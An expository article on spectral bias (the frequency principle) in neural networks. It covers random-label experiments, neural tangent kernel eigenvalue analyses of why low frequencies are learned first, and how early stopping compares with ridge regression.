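# Does learning low frequencies first explain why neural networks generalise?

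## What is the puzzle, and what is the proposed explanation?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Given an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, it computes an output, such as a guess at what the photograph shows. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the known answers, or labels, on a set of examples. The usual method, gradient descent, measures the error on the examples (the loss), works out which small change to the parameters would reduce it fastest, makes that change, and repeats these steps many thousands of times. Stochastic gradient descent, the common variant, estimates the error from a small random batch of examples at each step.

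Neural networks are trained to generalise, that is, to predict accurately on data not used in training. Statisticians have long treated a perfect fit to the training data as a warning sign, because a model flexible enough to reproduce all the noise in the data will usually predict badly, a failure known as overfitting. Modern networks have millions or billions of parameters, and they are overparameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than they need to fit the training data exactly. Many of them reach interpolation, where they fit every training label exactly, including the noise, yet they often predict well. Xu, Zhang and Luo (2022), in *Overview frequency principle/spectral bias in deep learning*, trace the question back to 1995, when the statistician Leo Breiman asked why heavily parameterised networks do not overfit.

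Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain that standard statistical learning theory guarantees a small gap between training error and error on new data only when the learner chooses from a limited set of functions. The richer the set, the weaker the guarantee, and for large networks it is useless. An experiment with meaningless labels undermined the suggestion that the guarantee might still apply because gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of what a network can express.

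### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks on two versions of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs with 50,000 training images in ten classes. One version kept the original labels. In the other, every label was drawn at random from the ten classes, so a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck. Because the random labels have no relation to the pictures, no method can be expected to classify more than about 10 per cent of new images correctly. The training settings were the same for both versions, with the usual explicit safeguards against overfitting switched off. The table gives the networks' accuracies in per cent.

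| Network | Parameters | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

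An Inception network with about 33 parameters per training image memorised 50,000 random labels. When the labels were real, the same network, trained the same way, classified 85.75 per cent of new photographs correctly. A larger Inception network, trained on about 1.28 million ImageNet images in 1,000 categories, reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy on random labels. With true labels and no safeguards against overfitting, it classified 59.80 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing.

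Randomising the labels changes only the data. An explanation that refers only to the network's size, design or optimiser therefore applies equally to the run that generalised and the run that did not. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if gradient descent could reach only simple functions, training error on the random labels should have been high, and it was not. Explicit safeguards against overfitting do not explain generalisation either. Random cropping of the images together with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent, a useful but modest gain. All four networks in the table fitted the true labels perfectly, yet their test accuracies differ by up to 35 points, so a perfect fit is a poor guide to how well a network will predict.

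Infinitely many functions pass through any finite set of training points, and they can differ everywhere else. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one function over others that fit the data equally well. This bias can come from the network's design, its initial weights or the training procedure. Implicit regularisation is a preference for simpler solutions that comes from the training procedure and not from a penalty in the loss. Zhang and colleagues gave a small example. In a linear model with more weights than data points, stochastic gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the exact fit with the smallest weights, even though the loss does not penalise large weights. The corresponding preference in deep networks is much less clear, but one candidate is a preference for functions that vary slowly.

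### Function frequency and image frequency

Fourier analysis writes a function as a sum of waves. The slow waves give the broad shape and the fast ones fill in fine detail. Function frequency here means how fast a network's output changes as its input changes. A function with mostly low frequencies is smooth, so nearby inputs get similar outputs, while one with strong high frequencies can change sharply between nearby inputs.

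Function frequency describes how fast a classifier's answer changes as its input changes, while image frequency describes how fast brightness changes from one pixel to the next. A photograph of a brick wall has high image frequencies because it is full of sharp edges, but a classifier that still calls it "wall" when every pixel shifts slightly has a low function frequency around that photograph. A blank grey square has no image frequency above zero, but a classifier whose answer flips when one pixel darkens a little has a high function frequency there. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) draws the distinction with handwritten digits of 784 pixels each. The classifier is a function of 784 variables, and its frequency along any one of them measures how fast the answer changes with that pixel's brightness.

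### Fitting three sine waves

With 784 inputs nobody can plot the function or compute its full Fourier transform, so the clearest demonstration uses one input and one output. Xu and colleagues trained a network to fit

f(x) = sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x)

from 201 evenly spaced points between −3.14 and 3.14. The network had a single hidden layer of 8,000 units, which comes to roughly 24,000 parameters for 201 data points. Its activation function (the bend that each unit applies to its input) was the smooth S-shaped curve tanh. They started from small random weights, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and used all the data at every step of Adam, a popular form of gradient descent.

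At intervals during training they took the discrete Fourier transform of the target and of the network's output h at the training points:

f̂(k) = (1/n) Σⱼ f(xⱼ) e^(−i2πjk/n), and likewise ĥ(k).

Each of these is a complex number that records the height and the position of the wave with frequency k. The points cover one cycle of sin(x), so the three components of the target appear at k = 1, 3 and 5. The relative error at each frequency is then

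Δ(k) = |ĥ(k) − f̂(k)| / |f̂(k)|.

The error at each frequency equals 1 if the output lacks that wave and 0 if the output reproduces it exactly. The error fell very quickly at frequency 1, much more slowly at frequency 3, and last at frequency 5. The three waves have the same height, so height cannot explain this order.

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) ran a harder test in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. Their target was a sum of ten waves with frequencies from 5 to 50, sampled at 200 points. Their network had six layers of 256 units with ReLU, an activation function made of two straight pieces. In one version, all the waves had the same height. In the other, the height rose with frequency from 0.1 to 1, so the fastest wave contributed the most to the loss. The network still fitted the slow waves first.

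The Jacobi method, a classical step-by-step way to solve systems of equations, removes high-frequency errors before low-frequency ones. Xu and colleagues observed the opposite order when they solved the same equation with a neural network. Something about networks and gradient descent produces this low-to-high order. For very wide networks, theorists trace it to a kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Xu and colleagues also report the order in image classifiers, where it has to be measured indirectly.

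### From the order of learning to generalisation

In 2018, two groups independently arrived at the idea that gradient training tends to fit the low frequencies of a function before the high ones. Rahaman and colleagues called this spectral bias, and Xu, Zhang and Xiao, in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, called it the frequency principle. Earlier experiments by Arpit and colleagues had suggested that networks learn simple patterns first, and Rahaman and colleagues saw their own results as a first step towards making that observation precise.

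Researchers hoped from the beginning that the tendency to learn low frequencies first would explain generalisation. Xu and colleagues argued for this in 2018. A finite training set carries information only up to a certain frequency, which for evenly spaced points is one wave cycle for every two points. Above that limit the data impose no constraint. A network could add to its output a fast wave of any height that crosses zero at every training point, and the training loss would not change. Most functions that fit the training points contain large waves of this kind, so they predict badly between the points. On Xu and colleagues' account, gradient training keeps these unconstrained high frequencies small. Natural signals such as images and sounds also have little power at high frequencies, so the learned function resembles the one that produced the data even above the limit, and the network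 generalises.

The argument needs a network whose output is smooth before training and a target with little high-frequency content. When the same group drew the initial weights with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 0.1, the initial output fluctuated strongly, and the trained network fitted the training points but overfitted badly between them. The second condition is plausible for photographs because, as Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2021) remark in *Linear Frequency Principle Model to Understand the Absence of Overfitting*, a slight change to a picture rarely changes what it shows. Their theory predicts that networks will fail to generalise when the target has a lot of high-frequency content. The standard example is the parity function, which multiplies inputs that are each +1 or −1, so flipping any one of them flips the answer.

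### Three separate claims

Discussions of spectral bias often run together three statements that need different evidence:

1. Gradient training fits the low frequencies of a target before the high ones.
2. A network whose training stops early is therefore smooth.
3. A network that trains to the end is smooth because of the order in which it learned.

The statement about order is the best supported of the three. Wang and Gu (2026), in *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, studied models that are weighted sums of fixed functions, with only the weights trained. They prove that the lower of two frequencies is learned first under certain conditions on the functions and the frequencies, but they state that lower frequencies do not always converge faster.

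Early stopping means ending training before the training loss reaches its minimum. If networks learn low frequencies first, one whose training stops early has learned the low-frequency components of the target and little of the high-frequency ones, so we should expect it to be smooth. Whether it also predicts better depends on what it has not learned, and it is more likely to when the high-frequency components of the labels are mostly noise.

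The statement about fully trained networks is the one that would answer the random-label puzzle, because the networks in that experiment had fitted every true label and still generalised. It does not follow from the order of learning alone. By the end of training, the network has fitted the fast components in its training labels as well as the slow ones. "Smooth" can then only mean that the network oscillates no more than the labels require, and the order in which it learned the components need not settle that. If exactly one setting of a model's parameters fits the data, any successful training method will arrive at that setting, whether it picks up the slow waves first or last. An overparameterised network has many settings that fit, so the path training takes may matter, but that has to be shown. *On the exact computation of linear frequency principle dynamics and its generalization*,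 a paper from 2020, acknowledges this gap when it describes earlier papers as having speculated, from training behaviour, that networks prefer a low-frequency fit. It derived such a preference for very wide two-layer networks. Zhang and colleagues went further in 2021 and proposed that the same mechanism, in which learning low frequencies first leads to a low-frequency fit, applies to deep networks in general.

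Even if the final function is smooth, that would not fully explain why the network generalises. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function, however defined, to good prediction. The classical theorems concern the size of the set of functions from which the learner chooses. On this view, a preference for smooth functions helps only when the target function is smooth, and calling smooth functions "simple" does not justify that assumption about the data. Recent descriptions of spectral bias tend to be similarly cautious. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), a physics paper that applies spectral bias, calls it a partial explanation of why deep networks generalise on natural data.

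## Why does gradient descent fit smooth components first?

The clearest answer comes from very wide networks trained on a squared loss, where the error obeys an equation with an exact solution. Write f(x) for the network's output at input x, and θ for the full list of its weights. The training points are x₁ to xₙ, with labels y₁ to yₙ, and the residual r is the list of current errors, rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors. Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, with continuous time t, and it moves the weights according to

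dθ/dt = −Σⱼ rⱼ ∇f(xⱼ).

Here ∇f(xⱼ) lists how strongly the output at xⱼ responds to each weight. When the weights move, the output at every other input moves too. To find by how much, multiply the movement of each weight by the response of f(x) to that weight, and add up over all the weights:

df(x)/dt = −Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) rⱼ, where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

K is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. By this measure, two inputs are similar when the same changes to the weights raise the output at both. The labels do not move, so at the training points the residual changes exactly as the output does:

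dr/dt = −K r,

where K now stands for the n × n table of kernel values between training points.

This table generally changes during training because the responses depend on the weights. In a very wide network, each weight barely moves and K stays close to its starting value. In the limit of infinite width, K is constant. Training with a fixed kernel is called the kernel regime, and training in which the kernel changes to suit the task is called feature learning.

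With K fixed, the equation splits into independent parts. K has n eigenvectors v₁ to vₙ, which are patterns of error across the training points that K rescales without changing their shape: K vᵢ = λᵢ vᵢ. The scaling factor λᵢ is the eigenvalue. If cᵢ is the amount of pattern vᵢ in the residual, then dcᵢ/dt = −λᵢ cᵢ, and so

cᵢ(t) = cᵢ(0) exp(−λᵢ t).

Each pattern of error shrinks independently of the others and takes about 3/λᵢ to fall to 5 per cent of its starting size. The starting size does not affect this time, which fits Rahaman and colleagues' finding that making the fast waves taller did not make the network learn them earlier.

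With unlimited training data, the eigenvectors become eigenfunctions, defined at every possible input and not only at the training points. The eigenvalues can differ enormously. In *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks*, Bowman and Montúfar (2022) computed them for a small convolutional network on handwritten digits and a wide shallow network on CIFAR-10, and in both cases found a few very large eigenvalues followed by a long tail of small ones.

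### Why smooth patterns have large eigenvalues

Frequency matters because of the shape of the kernel, and appears nowhere in the derivation above. Multiplying a pattern of errors by K replaces each error with a weighted sum of the errors at all the training points, and for ordinary networks the errors at the most similar inputs count the most. If the pattern varies slowly, neighbouring errors have the same sign and the sum is large, but if it oscillates quickly, nearby positive and negative errors cancel and the sum is small. The updates to the network's weights cancel in the same way, so a smooth error changes the weights more than a rapidly oscillating error of the same size.

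This becomes exact when the inputs are spread evenly around a circle. The kernel then depends only on the angle between two inputs, and its eigenfunctions are the ordinary sine and cosine waves. The eigenvalue at frequency k is the kernel's own Fourier coefficient at k. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, worked these out for a two-layer ReLU network in which only the first layer trains. For two inputs separated by an angle θ of at most π, the kernel is

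K(θ) = (1 + cos θ)(π − |θ|) / 4π,

which falls from 1/2 when the inputs coincide to 0 when they are on opposite sides of the circle. Its Fourier coefficients are

- λ(1) = 1/π² + 1/8,
- λ(k) = 1/(π²k²) for odd k from 3 upwards,
- λ(k) = (k² + 1)/(π²(k² − 1)²) for even k.

As k grows, the odd and even formulas both approach 1/(π²k²), so learning time grows as the square of the frequency. By this rule, frequencies 1, 5 and 10 have learning times in the ratio 1 : 25 : 100. With the exact eigenvalues, the gap between frequency 1 and the other two is larger, because the extra 1/8 speeds up the learning of frequency 1.

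| Frequency k | Eigenvalue | Learning time relative to k = 1 | Same, by the k² rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.226 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0563 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.0113 | 20 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.00405 | 56 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.00104 | 217 | 100 |

From frequency 5 to frequency 10 the exact time rises by a factor of 3.9, close to the 4 that the rule gives.

Basri and colleagues then trained networks on single waves sampled at 1,001 points and counted the passes through the data needed to reduce the error to 5 per cent. The number of passes grew as k^1.94 both for a two-layer network with 4,000 hidden units and for a network with five hidden layers of only 256 units. For a ten-layer network with connections that skip layers, it grew as k^2.11. The agreement is encouraging because the deeper networks are well outside the scope of the derivation, although a single wave on a circle is about the easiest possible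 target. In another demonstration, a network fitted the slower of two waves, with frequencies 4 and 14, after 50 passes and the whole target after about 22,000. The whole target therefore took about 440 times as many passes, whereas the k² rule gives a factor of about 12. This comparison is loose because it sets a visible fit to one wave against a full fit to both, so the example is better evidence for the order of learning than for its rate.

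### More than two dimensions

On a sphere in d dimensions, the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart of sines and cosines, and their degree k acts as their frequency. For evenly spread data and ReLU networks, the eigenvalues fall roughly as k^−d. On the ordinary sphere (d = 3), the learning times for frequencies 1, 5 and 10 should therefore be in the ratio 1 : 125 : 1,000. Basri and colleagues measured exponents from 2.74 to 3.13 there.

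The k^−d law describes frequencies k much higher than the dimension d, but images have hundreds or thousands of pixels, so the relevant frequencies are much lower than d. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, derived a bound for this case that shrinks by a factor of about d with each further degree. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, found the same scaling and pointed out that no existing image data set is large enough to reveal the eigenvalues beyond the first few degrees. There are about d^k/k! separate patterns of degree k, or roughly 5 × 10¹¹ for 576 pixels and degree 5, while ImageNet has about 15 million images.

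Cao and colleagues also proved the general statement about speeds for two-layer ReLU networks, with any distribution of inputs and any labels. If the network is wide enough and the sample large enough, the part of the error in the leading eigenfunctions shrinks at every step, up to a small leftover, at least as fast as the rate set by the smallest eigenvalue in that group. The required width and sample size depend on that eigenvalue, so a network too narrow to fit the whole target can still learn its smooth part. They tested this with 1,000 inputs on a sphere in ten dimensions and a target made of patterns of degrees 1, 2 and 4. The errors in these patterns vanished in that order, even when the higher degrees had larger amplitudes.

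### An argument from the activation function

Xu and colleagues explain the ordering in a way that needs neither great width nor a fixed kernel. Take one input, one hidden layer and the activation tanh, so that the network is a sum of terms aⱼ tanh(wⱼx + bⱼ). The Fourier transform of such a term falls off exponentially with frequency, because tanh is smooth. By Parseval's theorem, which equates the total squared size of a function with that of its Fourier transform, the squared loss is a sum of separate losses, one for each frequency. The gradient is then also a sum over frequencies. The contribution of frequency k to the gradient for unit j has a size of about

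A(k) exp(−π|k| / 2|wⱼ|),

where A(k) is the remaining error at that frequency and the other factors are of order one.

Suppose the errors at frequencies 1 and 5 are equal. With wⱼ = 1, frequency 1 contributes about 535 times as much to the gradient as frequency 5, so the low-frequency error almost entirely determines which way the weight moves. With wⱼ = 10, it contributes less than twice as much. This matches the earlier experiment in which large initial weights led to overfitting. The argument is heuristic because it describes which errors dominate the gradient at a given moment but does not prove how fast any of them will vanish.

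The activation function strongly affects how much faster a network learns low frequencies than high ones. ReLU has a corner, so its Fourier transform falls only as a power of the frequency. In the kernel regime, according to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, the gap in learning speed between low and high frequencies is polynomial for activations like ReLU and exponential for infinitely smooth ones.

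### What alters the order

If low frequencies converge first because of the activation's spectrum, an activation with more power at high frequencies should weaken that ordering. Xu and colleagues tested this with the Ricker function, a bump of adjustable width with a dip on either side. With the wider bump, low frequencies still converged first. With a bump a third as wide, no frequency converged faster than the others, and the trained network oscillated badly between the training points.

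Hong, Siegel and colleagues reached a similar result in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) with the "hat" activation, which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and is zero everywhere else. They analysed a network with n units at fixed, evenly spaced positions, in which only the output weights train. For ReLU, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest grows as n⁴, which is on the order of 10⁸ for 100 units. For a hat scaled to the spacing, the ratio stays bounded as n grows. A plausible reason is that each ReLU unit affects the output everywhere to its right, while a hat unit affects only a short stretch. Because the positions are fixed, the kernel stays constant during training and the result holds at any width, but the analysis doesn't cover training in which units move.

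Hong and colleagues then repeated the three-sine test, this time training all the weights. The ReLU network learned the waves in order of frequency, as the tanh network did, but the hat network did not. However, they started the hat network from weights eight times larger (a standard deviation of 0.8 against 0.1), and large weights weaken the ordering by themselves. This comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the activation function, and the eigenvalue calculation is better evidence for it.

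A small change in network design can break this ordering. Basri and colleagues found that a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to each unit's input) cannot represent odd frequencies from 3 upwards. The eigenvalues for these frequencies are zero, so the network can learn frequency 4 but not frequency 3. When they fitted such a network to 51 points from cos(3θ), it passed through every point by combining even frequencies, but it fitted the function badly between the points. Gradient descent learns components in order of their eigenvalues, so it learns low frequencies first only when the eigenvalues fall as frequency rises.

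Depth and the size of the initial weights also matter. Yang and Salman studied inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, where the simplest patterns depend on one coordinate and the most complex is the parity function. For ReLU networks they found the expected preference for simple patterns. For networks with S-shaped activations, they could make this preference arbitrarily weak by raising the variance of the initial weights and adding layers, and in the extreme case an untrained network looked like white noise. They still proved a weak form of the ordering, in which a more complex pattern never has a larger eigenvalue than a simpler one, although odd and even degrees have to be compared separately, as the missing odd frequencies show. They also found that depth helps a network learn complex patterns only up to an optimal number of layers, beyond which those patterns' share of the kernel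 falls.

Real data are rarely spread evenly, which also affects how fast each frequency is learned. In *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020) solved the circle case again for data denser on some arcs than others. The time to learn frequency k in a region of density p is proportional to k²/p. Frequency 10 therefore takes as long in one region as frequency 5 does in a region with a quarter of the density. In a test with densities in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, the measured speeds were in the ratio 1 : 1.96 : 3.89. On the ordinary sphere, density ratios of 2, 3 and 4 gave speed ratios of only 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99, which the group attributed to sampling.

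In one of their examples, the network took 40 passes to fit the slow wave where data were sparse, and by then it had already fitted most of the fast wave where data were dense. It learned low frequencies first within each region, but not across the whole input space. Even so, *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) proves that the ordering persists for uneven data, and Cao and colleagues observed it with three uneven distributions on the sphere.

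The same 2020 study compared deep and shallow networks. At high frequencies, learning slows at the same rate in both as frequency increases. At low frequencies, the eigenvalues of deep networks fall more gently, so a deep network learns frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as frequencies 1 to 5, while a shallow network does not.

Changing the loss can also speed up the learning of high frequencies. Xu and colleagues added a term that penalises errors in the slope of the output as well as in its value. Taking a derivative multiplies each wave's amplitude by its frequency, so this loss weights the squared error at frequency k by 1 + k². In their test, the high frequencies converged much faster. With the circle eigenvalues in the table above, this weighting would remove most of the ordering. Frequencies 5 and 10 would take the same time, and frequency 1 would be only about four times faster. Networks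 that solve differential equations in physics are often trained on a loss that contains derivatives, so the usual order may weaken or disappear there.

### Low frequencies as one case of a wider bias

Two papers from 2026 suggest that something more fundamental than frequency determines what a network learns first. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) studies networks with smooth, bounded activations, such as tanh and sine, as first their width and then their depth goes to infinity. Their initial weights are set at the critical point, where information about how similar two inputs are survives through any number of layers. The kernel then becomes proportional to the correlation between the network's outputs for the two inputs. For inputs of moderate size, this is close to the correlation between the inputs themselves, so the network learns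 fastest along the principal modes of the data set, the patterns along which its examples vary most.

Whether those modes are low frequencies depends on how the data are represented. In their example a single number x passes through a layer of random sine waves, whose frequencies scatter around a value μ with spread σ, before it enters the network. The eigenvalue at function frequency ω is then proportional to

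exp(−(ω − μ)²/2σ²) + exp(−(ω + μ)²/2σ²).

If μ = 0, the eigenvalue is largest at frequency zero, and the network learns low frequencies first, as usual. If μ = 5 and σ = 1, the eigenvalue at frequency 5 is about 134,000 times the one at frequency zero, so the network learns waves near frequency 5 first and the average level much later. On this account, the low-frequency preference depends on both the network and the data representation, so changing the representation can change the preference.

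*The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay, 2026) reaches a related conclusion for networks that map one whole curve to another, in this case a force to the solution of the Poisson equation. Frequency here means the frequency of detail within each curve, which is closer to image frequency than to function frequency, so the result bears more on the mechanism than on the claim about generalisation. In the simplest linear model, the paper shows that the learning speed at each frequency equals the variance of the training forces at that frequency. The model therefore learns all frequencies at the same rate if the variance is the same everywhere, but if the variance falls as k⁻⁴ with frequency k, frequency 10 takes 10,000 times as long to learn as frequency 1.

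In their dense nonlinear networks, by contrast, the final error was nearly the same size at every frequency except the lowest. The true solution has little power at high frequencies, though, so the relative error rose with frequency. Anyone who measures only relative error could mistake this for slow learning of high frequencies. The three-sine experiment avoids the problem because its waves all have the same height.

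### How much the theory assumes

The eigenvalue account is exact only for infinitely wide networks whose kernel stays fixed during training. Theorems for finite networks can require impractical widths. The 2020 theorem of Basri and colleagues for deep networks requires a width that grows at least as the 24th power of the number of training points, so ten points would require something like 10²⁴ units per layer. Bowman and Montúfar's result requires far less, because the width can grow in proportion to the number of samples. It shows that the order in which components are learned holds on new inputs as well as on the training set, for fully connected, convolutional and residual networks. However, it covers only a limited period at the start of training, and it excludes ReLU because the activation must be smooth.

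Networks of practical size also learn features, so their kernel changes during training and its initial eigenfunctions may not be the ones that matter later. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own results. Ainslie and colleagues address it by computing the kernel over the last steps of training, including the adjustments the Adam optimiser makes to each weight's step. This links the remaining error to the kernel at that stage, but it does not predict at the start of training the order in which the network will learn components.

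Some results do not assume a fixed kernel. Rahaman and colleagues bounded how fast the error can change when the target is a single wave of frequency k, and the bound falls as 1/k. Because this is only an upper bound, it does not guarantee that low frequencies converge quickly. The broadest theorem, published by Luo and colleagues in 2021, covers networks with any number of layers and a general loss. It assumes unlimited data, a target, data distribution and activation that are all sufficiently smooth, and a training run in which the loss converges while the weights stay bounded. Under these conditions, the share of the change in loss that comes from frequencies above a chosen cut-off shrinks as a power of that cut-off. Xu and colleagues, including Luo, describe the theorem as only qualitative and too coarse to distinguish the effects of different network structures.

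## What does stopping training early do?

A network that stops training at time t has learned part of each component of its labels, and the equations of the previous section give the fraction. Suppose that the output starts at zero, and let yᵢ be the amount of pattern vᵢ in the labels. The error in that pattern starts at size yᵢ and shrinks by the factor exp(−λᵢt), so the output at time t contains

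fᵢ(t) = (1 − exp(−λᵢt)) yᵢ.

The factor in front of yᵢ works as a filter. It is close to 1 for patterns with eigenvalues well above 1/t and close to 0 for those with eigenvalues well below 1/t. Longer training lowers the cut-off.

Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared size of the weights, filters in nearly the same way. In the kernel regime the output depends linearly on how far the weights have moved, and a movement of size w along the direction that produces pattern i changes the output by √λᵢ w. For each pattern, ridge regression with penalty μ therefore minimises

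½(√λᵢ w − yᵢ)² + ½μw²,

and the best w gives the output

fᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + μ) · yᵢ.

Setting μ = 1/t makes the two filters similar. Both keep most of each pattern with a large eigenvalue and damp patterns with small eigenvalues. In relative terms, the shares they leave unlearned differ most for strong patterns. Stopped training leaves exp(−λt) and ridge regression leaves 1/(1 + λt). When λt = 15, these shares are 0.00003 per cent and 6.25 per cent.

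Both methods favour smooth functions only when the large eigenvalues belong to low frequencies.

### A worked example

Take three waves with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and eigenvalues 1, 1/9 and 1/25, which follow the k² rule for networks on a circle. The true coefficients are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the target is mostly slow, and each observed coefficient carries noise with variance 0.04. If a wave has true coefficient a and noise variance σ², and the filter keeps a share g of what it observes, the expected squared error in that wave is

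a²(1 − g)² + σ²g².

The first term, the squared bias, measures how much of the target the model has not yet learned. The second, the variance, measures how much noise it has learned. Training raises g, which reduces the bias and increases the variance.

The table shows both filters at t = 15. It also shows the error of stopped training for this slow target and for a fast target, whose coefficients are reversed to 0, 0.5 and 1.

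| Frequency | Eigenvalue | Share kept, stopped at t = 15 | Share kept, ridge with penalty 1/15 | Error, slow target | Error, fast target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.938 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 0.811 | 0.625 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 1/25 | 0.451 | 0.375 | 0.008 | 0.309 |
| Total | | | | 0.083 | 0.385 |

At convergence the model reproduces the labels exactly, including the noise, and its error is 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for either target. For the slow target, stopping at t = 15 cuts the error by about 30 per cent. Nearly all of this reduction comes from frequency 5, where the labels are pure noise and the model has fitted less than half of it. For the fast target, stopping at the same time more than triples the error, because most of the signal is now at frequency 5 and the model has learned only 45 per cent of it.

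Choosing a better time does not rescue early stopping for the fast target. For a single wave the best share to keep is a²/(a² + σ²), and gradient flow reaches it at time

t = ln(1 + a²/σ²)/λ.

For the slow target, the ideal stopping times for frequencies 1, 3 and 5 are 3.3, 17.8 and 0. All three have to share one stopping time, and the best is about 14.5. For the fast target, the ideal times are 0, 17.8 and 81, and the best shared time is about 81. Stopping then gives an error of 0.118, barely below the 0.12 at convergence. Ridge regression with its best penalty has an error of 0.087 on the slow target, slightly worse than early stopping, and 0.117 on the fast target, slightly better.

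### Noise at high and low frequencies

Xu and colleagues observed the favourable case in a real network in 2018. Their target was sin(x) rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.5, which makes a staircase, with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. The training set had 300 evenly spaced points between −10 and 10, and the test set had 6,000. The network had four hidden layers of 200, 200, 200 and 100 tanh units, or about 101,000 parameters. They trained it with Adam, using the full training set at every step.

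The training loss fell to a very small value, while the test loss fell to a minimum and then rose. At the minimum, the network's output was smooth and reproduced the dominant low-frequency peak of the target. The Fourier transforms of the training and test data agreed only around that peak, and noise swamped the training data at higher frequencies. The test loss rose as the network began to fit this noise. The experiment agrees with the filter formula, although the network has a finite width and its kernel can change during training. It covers only one target and one noise level, and the target suits early stopping because almost all of its power lies at low frequencies.

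Such targets may be common. Basri and colleagues noted that in signal processing the noise often has much larger high-frequency components than the signal.

Stopping early can fail when the noise has lower frequencies than the signal. The deep image prior, a method for cleaning up photographs, trains a network to reproduce a single corrupted picture and stops before the network has reproduced the corruption. The frequencies here are image frequencies, but the argument has the same form. *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior* (2019) reports that stopping early acts like a low-pass filter, which lets slow variation through and blocks fine detail. In a test designed to make the method fail, low-frequency noise was added to two standard pictures full of fine texture. After 20 iterations the network had fitted the noise but not the texture, and after 500 it reproduced the noisy input perfectly.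 No stopping time recovers the clean picture, because the network learns the noise before the texture.

Early stopping can also help when training to the end gives a bad fit for reasons other than noise. Xu and colleagues used gradient descent to fit 12 evenly spaced points with a degree-11 polynomial. Only one such polynomial passes through all the points, and it swings widely near the ends of the interval (Runge's phenomenon). Gradient descent still learned the low frequencies first, so stopping early can avoid much of the swinging that full training would produce.

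### When to stop

Early stopping is older than the theory of spectral bias. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, trace it to 1974 in applied mathematics, where it kept small errors in the data from causing large errors in the solutions of equations, and to 1989 in neural networks.

*On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning* (Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto, 2007) derives a stopping time for kernel methods by comparing two runs of gradient descent. One run trains on the m available examples, and the other, which is imaginary, trains on the whole distribution they come from. Both start from the zero function and drift apart as the training time t increases. The imaginary run's distance from the target shrinks at least as fast as t^−r, up to a constant, while the gap between the two runs grows no faster than t/√m. The exponent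 r measures how strongly the target concentrates in patterns with large eigenvalues. If aᵢ is the target's coefficient on pattern i and λᵢ is that pattern's eigenvalue, the sum of aᵢ²/λᵢ^(2r) has to stay finite, so a larger r requires the coefficients to fall off faster.

The two distances balance when t is about m^(1/(2r+2)). For r = 1, this gives 10 steps with 10,000 examples, and the guaranteed error falls as m^(−1/4). Yao and colleagues state that these rates are not the best possible. The rule also requires knowing r, which depends on the unknown target.

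Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, showed how to choose the stopping time without knowing the target. Their rule uses only the training data, whereas the usual practice is to hold out some examples and stop when the error on them begins to rise. For several families of kernels, their rule achieves the best possible worst-case error rate.

### Stopped training against ridge regression

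The similarity of the two filters suggests that the two methods should predict about equally well. Ali and colleagues proved a version of this by comparing gradient flow at time t with ridge regression at penalty 1/t, one pattern at a time. With x = λt, the share of a pattern that gradient flow leaves unlearned, exp(−x), is never larger than ridge's share, 1/(1 + x), so stopped training never has more bias. The share it learns, 1 − exp(−x), is at most 1.2985 times ridge's x/(1 + x), so the variance of stopped training is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times as large. The total error of stopped training in estimating the weights is therefore at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, at every t and for every target. The same bound holds for predictions at the training inputs. For predictions at new inputs, they proved it only on average over targets whose weights are equally likely to point in any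 direction.

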